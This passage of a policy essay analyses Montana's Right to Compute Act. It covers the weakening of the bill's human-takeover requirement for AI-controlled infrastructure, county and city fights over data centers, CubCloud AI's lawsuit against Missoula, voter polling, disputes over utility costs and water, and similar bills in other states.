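| Risk management policy | Must include a fallback plan, with annual review and testing | Must be reasonable and consider a recognized framework |
| Government interests that can justify a restriction | Public health or safety | Protection of the public generally |

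If an AI system controlled the gates of a private dam, the introduced bill would have required the owner to ensure that a person could take over and to test each year whether the crew could run the dam without the system. The Act lets the owner give the system control of the gates before writing the policy.

The Act may not cover the dam. A system is "critical" only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act doesn't define. The term and many of the Act's exceptions resemble those in Colorado's 2024 AI law, where the term meant decisions about matters such as a person's job, loan or housing. Opening a dam's gate isn't that kind of decision. But a court would probably read the term more broadly in Montana's Act, because otherwise the section on infrastructure would apply to almost no infrastructure.

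A universal shutdown rule has drawbacks, because some equipment must react faster than a person can, and abruptly returning to manual control could itself cause an accident. But the bill as introduced allowed a reasonable time for the change and required deployers to consider disruptions. The amendment could have exempted the difficult cases and kept the annual test for the rest.

Other changes favored the government. The introduced bill recognized only compelling interests "in public health or safety". The enrolled bill dropped those words, which makes it easier to defend a rule against financial fraud, for example. It also removed "fee" from the list of government actions the Act covers, so a county that charges data centers a fee may have an easier time in court, unless a judge treats the fee as a "condition", which is still on the list.

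The House passed the Senate's text unchanged, but the vote split along party lines. All eight Democrats on the House committee had voted for the bill, but a week later House Democrats opposed it 38 to 3 (Olness and Dietrich, 2025, *2025 Capitol Tracker*), and the roll calls don't include members' reasons.

Reporters were still describing the old version of the bill. In March, the radio report *Montana lawmakers consider regulations for artificial intelligence* (Desroches, 2025) said that the bill provided for a return to human control in an emergency. After the signing, Western Montana News listed a shutdown mechanism among the Act's safety protocols. The bill's official short title may have misled the reporters, since it still refers to "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

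## Whom the right protects: the dispute over data centers

The Frontier Institute presents the right to compute as a protection for every Montanan. The Act's wording helps the institute's case, since the operative sentence in Montana Code Annotated refers to "citizens' fundamental rights" and the definitions cover a student's laptop as fully as a warehouse of servers. Critics, including local officials, think the Act mainly shields companies from regulation. Both sides can accept the Act's wording, because they disagree about who will end up using the law.

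### Citizens and companies

The institute's reading makes the most sense given how people use AI. Few people own the chips needed to run a large model. A student in Miles City who asks a chatbot about chemistry is using a machine in a data center, and if enough places refuse data centers, she may pay more for the service. Press freedom similarly protects newspaper owners partly for the sake of readers. Small firms may also gain more from the right than large ones, which can afford to lobby a city council for an exception.

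The critics' best argument is that the Act does more for developers than for people at home. It binds cities and counties, but the legislature can override it. Local governments rarely regulate what people do on their laptops. They regulate land, noise and water, and the computer owners affected by those rules are mostly companies with large buildings. Supporters expect companies to use such a right too. In the Abundance Institute's *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), testimony on a similar Ohio bill, Taylor Barkley asks the state to set out how "citizens and corporations" could dispute violations.

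Data centers also affect people who don't own the computers in them. In KPAX's *Broadview resident proposes putting data center approval to voters*, which covers groundwater worries in Golden Valley County, Mayor Diane Buroff asked why some people's rights were "more important than the other people that are outside the property line". Senator Zolnikov holds that companies may innovate as long as they don't cross other people's property lines. That principle would seem to put him on Buroff's side if a data center drained a neighbor's well. The Act lets governments act against nuisances, but a neighbor may not be able to prove one until the well is dry. A county could make a better argument from the state constitution's right to a clean and healthful environment.

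### Yellowstone County

In August 2025, four months after the governor signed the Act, Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center at Broadview, north of Billings. Residents filled county commission meetings with complaints about water and energy rates. According to Mountain Journal, Kassi Solberg, who homesteads near Broadview, proposed a special zoning ordinance and circulated a petition on accountability before she turned to a ballot initiative. The initiative would have required two-thirds of voters to approve any data center in the county. Vanderby reports that the petition drew more than 7,000 signatures.

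News From The States describes the threshold for approval as two-thirds of registered voters. On that wording, a data center would be rejected even if everyone who voted supported it, if turnout was below two-thirds.

Mark Morse, who chairs the commission, told Vanderby that the commissioners were "between a rock and a hard spot". Vanderby attributes their uncertainty about their powers to the Right to Compute Act. The county's dispute with Solberg, however, concerned a different legal problem. The Montana Supreme Court had recently held that a citizens' initiative cannot override a county's authority over land-use planning, so in July 2026 the commissioners voted to ask a district court whether Solberg's initiative was legal, according to KXLF's *Yellowstone County asks judge to weigh in*. In KXLF's *Broadview citizens still pursuing to have voters approve data centers*, Morse identified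 the case as *Treasure County v. Edlund*, which overturned a county initiative on wind energy. A court could strike down Solberg's initiative on the same ground without ruling on the right to compute.

Quantica supported the county's suit. Solberg called the suit "Big Government at its most obvious", and her lawyer, Brian Miller, had trouble seeing how the county could win. Tollefson reported in *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center* (2026) that the commissioners voted 3–0 in October to seek review of another initiative. That initiative would require the county to immediately disclose its employees' communications with the data center industry. This requirement would not limit anyone's use of computers, so the Right to Compute Act has little to do with it.

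The Act matters more for rules the commissioners might write themselves. They could probably set a noise limit at the property line, or require a developer to show that its wells would not lower the neighbors' water, since those rules address particular harms. A flat ban would be much harder to defend. But the commissioners cannot be sure which rules a judge would uphold, and a county that fears an expensive lawsuit may drop a rule it would have defended successfully. This is the critics' strongest evidence so far, although it shows that the Act has made officials cautious, not that it has taken away their powers.

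Developers had also proposed data centers in Butte. The group 406 People First sued Butte-Silver Bow County after officials rejected more than 4,500 petition signatures in a dispute over a deadline, according to Thompson (2026), in *Butte activist group sues county, seeks right to vote*.

### Voters' opposition

Most of the state sides with the petitioners. *Poll* (Juhlin, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of registered voters oppose building data centers in their city or in a neighboring county. Montana Free Press and Rutgers University's Eagleton center ran the survey from 27 August to 7 September 2026. Majorities in every party were opposed, and Democrats were the most likely to be strongly opposed.

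The May poll in the same series surveyed 815 registered voters, according to Daily Inter Lake (2026). The pollsters drew names at random from the state's voter file and texted people an invitation to answer online. The margin of error was 4.3 percentage points. If the September sample was anywhere near that size, chance could not have produced such a large majority.

The result doesn't establish general opposition to data centers, because the question was about nearby ones, and people often oppose large buildings near them that they would accept elsewhere. It also doesn't show whether voters want a ban or would settle for rules on power and water. The institute can fairly add that rights exist to protect people from majorities. That defense works better for a person publishing unpopular opinions than for a company seeking a large share of the local power supply, because the company's neighbors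 may bear some of its costs.

### Avery on electricity and water

In *Viewpoint*, an op-ed in the Missoula Current, the institute's Tanner Avery responds to a column that said data centers would drive up household bills. He argues that the neighbors would not have to bear these costs. He says that most of the American grid dates from the 1950s to the 1970s and needs expensive work anyway, and that transmission and distribution expenses rose 50% from 2019 to 2023. In his view, data centers would help pay for this work because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more customers.

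Avery does not name the study behind the 50% figure. If the figure is right, these expenses did far outpace inflation, as he says, since US consumer prices rose about 19% over the same years. But it covers costs up to 2023, before Quantica and others proposed their projects in Montana. It helps explain why bills have already gone up, but it is little help in predicting how a very large new customer would affect them.

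The argument about spreading costs holds only if a data center raises a utility's fixed costs by a smaller percentage than it raises sales. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year, sells 10 million megawatt-hours, and charges all customers the same rate. It must charge $10 per megawatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data center buys another 5 million megawatt-hours and the existing lines and plants can serve it, the charge falls to $6.67. If the utility must spend another $80 million a year on new lines and plants, the charge rises to $12. Households gain only if the data center adds less than $50 million a year.

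The size of the Montana projects makes that condition hard to meet. The Montana Legislature's *Data Centers 101* (2026) lists a 250-megawatt campus that Sabey wanted to build in Butte, though its purchase agreement for the site ended in May. It also lists a 75-megawatt cryptocurrency mine there, whose owner plans to add 150 megawatts. Quantica says it will supply all 1,000 megawatts that its much larger center needs, but KPAX reports that the company has also asked to run up to 7,235 megawatts through NorthWestern Energy's grid. A data center that makes its own power and stays off the grid would neither raise other people's bills nor help pay for the grid.

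Earthjustice's *Groups File Complaint to Stop NorthWestern Energy from Shifting Data Center Costs* makes the case against Avery. Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing the complainants, expects NorthWestern to need transmission upgrades and probably new power plants, and other customers' bills to rise. The institute forecasts the opposite, and both groups have an interest in their forecasts.

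Avery accepts that data centers should not get "a free ride" and wants large users to pay their share through separate tariffs or upfront payments. That would answer most of the objection if regulators insisted on it, but the public cannot yet tell whether they will. Juhlin reports that NorthWestern has signed redacted agreements to power some of the proposed centers, and Earthjustice says the utility asked regulators to keep its letters of intent confidential.

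Avery says that only about 22% of data centers are water-cooled and that most of those recycle the same water in a closed loop. He gives no source for the 22%, and even with one it would be weak evidence of how much water the industry uses, because the water-cooled centers might be the largest. A closed loop only moves heat away from the servers, so a building that then gets rid of the heat by evaporating water outside still uses a lot of water.

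He is right that data centers can use less water by using more electricity, and that Montana's cool, dry air suits cooling without water. But the extra electricity use means that the best answer to the complaint about wells makes the complaint about power somewhat worse. Golden Valley County would learn more from Quantica's own cooling plans than from a national average.

### CubCloud AI against Missoula

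The lawsuit that Yellowstone County feared was filed in Missoula. The dispute began in Bonner, outside the city, where the Idaho company Krambu wanted to build an AI data center that would start at 7 megawatts and might grow to 29. In July 2026, Missoula County's commissioners imposed a year-long moratorium on new AI data centers, as Volheim reported in *Missoula County officially adopts data-center moratorium*. Commissioner Josh Slotnick told the Flathead Beacon that the county's zoning was "pretty darn good circa 2021" but that data centers had changed since then.

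The moratorium did not apply inside the city, where a new zoning code allowed data centers only in heavy industrial areas. The zoning map had no such areas, so anyone who wanted to build a data center would have to persuade the city to rezone the land.

However, the code let a business keep computing equipment elsewhere if the equipment took up less than half of the building, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). CubCloud AI, founded in Missoula, used about 20% of its space for computing and so complied. City staff called this a "loophole", Weiss reported in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026). The city started work on an amendment in September, according to Volheim's *City of Missoula looking to amend zoning code* (2026), and the council adopted it in October. The new definition depends on how a business uses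 its equipment, regardless of floor area.

CubCloud sued on 4 November 2026. It argues that the ordinance stops it from expanding and does not meet the Right to Compute Act's requirements, because it serves no compelling interest and is not narrowly tailored. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that litigates for limited government, represents the company. Dave Roland of the institute said in a statement quoted by Fairbanks that the city was targeting data centers as "the wrong type of business". He argued that a rule meant to control noise, light and pollution would not have applied to CubCloud.

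City Attorney Ryan Sudbury said the city would defend the amendment if CubCloud served it with the suit. As of 10 November, the city had not responded in court, so no judge had ruled on the claim. Council member Kristen Jordan was preparing a two-year moratorium for heavy industrial zones, which would apply only if the city created such zones.

The city's best point is that the old rule was a poor one. A 100,000-square-foot warehouse with 49,000 square feet of servers would not have counted as a data center, but a small office with a server room covering 60% of its floor would have. The city can also argue that zoning has always worked by category, as when a town keeps a slaughterhouse away from homes without having to prove that it will smell.

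Under ordinary zoning law that would probably be enough. The Act requires more, and CubCloud seems to have the stronger argument. The city could have limited noise at the property line, or set a threshold for electricity use that would stop a hidden data center in a warehouse without affecting a small firm. If CubCloud's servers have not bothered anyone, the city will struggle to explain why it needed to restrict them. The city might instead argue that limiting one company's expansion does not infringe property rights or free expression. That argument would be the first test of the Act's disputed "which infringes" clause.

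A victory for CubCloud could help a small local firm or a whole industry, depending on what the judge orders. If the judge only forbids the city to apply the ordinance to CubCloud, the case will closely match the institute's description of the right. If the judge strikes down the amendment, a company with a huge warehouse also regains its loophole.

Missoula County has been more careful. In November its commissioners unanimously accepted a study of data centers' impacts and told staff to draft new rules on environmental and public safety harms (Fairbanks 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*). Rules based on that study should be easier to defend under the Act than the city's amendment, though a company could still challenge the moratorium.

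### The Big Sky Legal Project

CubCloud's lawyers came through the Big Sky Legal Project, a partnership between the Frontier and Goldwater Institutes. The Frontier Institute, which proposed the right to compute, is therefore helping to enforce it in court. Since the Act does not provide for legal fees, free lawyers are a significant help to a small company.

Kendall Cotton said the project would help "all Montanans, regardless of their means or legal knowledge", according to westernmt.news' *New Legal Project Offers Free Constitutional Representation for Montanans*. It helps people who cannot afford a lawyer, or whose case is worth too little money to justify hiring one. It takes cases about property, earning a living and equal educational opportunity, and the partners prefer those that could set a statewide precedent. People can apply through the Frontier Institute's website.

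These rules cover the kind of citizen the institute has in mind, such as someone whose town fines them for running servers in a garage. They also exclude disputes between private parties, which is a reasonable limit for a group that exists to challenge governments. But it means that a data center could apply for free help to sue the county, while a Broadview rancher who wanted to sue the data center over noise would have to find another lawyer.

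### Copies in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council adopted its model bill, a near copy of Montana's law, in August 2025, the same month that Quantica proposed its data center. A state that enacts the bill can expect the same arguments about zoning. In an R Street Institute article, Adam Thierer hoped that Montana's law would encourage other states to "counter the fear-based narratives" about AI. Cotton promoted Montana's example in an interview with Frazier on *Scaling Laws*, which Lawfare published on 27 March 2026, before Missoula's moratorium and the lawsuits.

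New Hampshire, where Keith Ammon's bill has passed the House, has come closest to following Montana. Ammon's failed constitutional amendment would have given the right to "individuals", which fits the institute's account of a citizen's right better than Montana's text does. It would also have forbidden "discriminatory rates" that unreasonably burden computing. A data center could have used that clause to challenge the separate tariffs that Avery recommends to protect households.

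Barkley testified on Ohio's House Bill 392 in October 2025, while it was before a House committee. He supported the bill but wanted it to use Montana's stricter definition of a compelling interest, because he feared that regulators would stretch a looser one. The bill says it would restrain state agencies and political subdivisions such as cities and counties, which is more explicit than Montana's reference to "any law".

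Legislators elsewhere will now vote in a different political climate from Montana's in early 2025. A guest column in the Flathead Beacon reports that 75 data center projects nationwide, worth about $130 billion, met organized opposition in the first three months of 2026. Its author has requested a bill for Montana's 2027 session that would ban large data centers statewide. The Right to Compute Act would not prevent the legislature from passing it.
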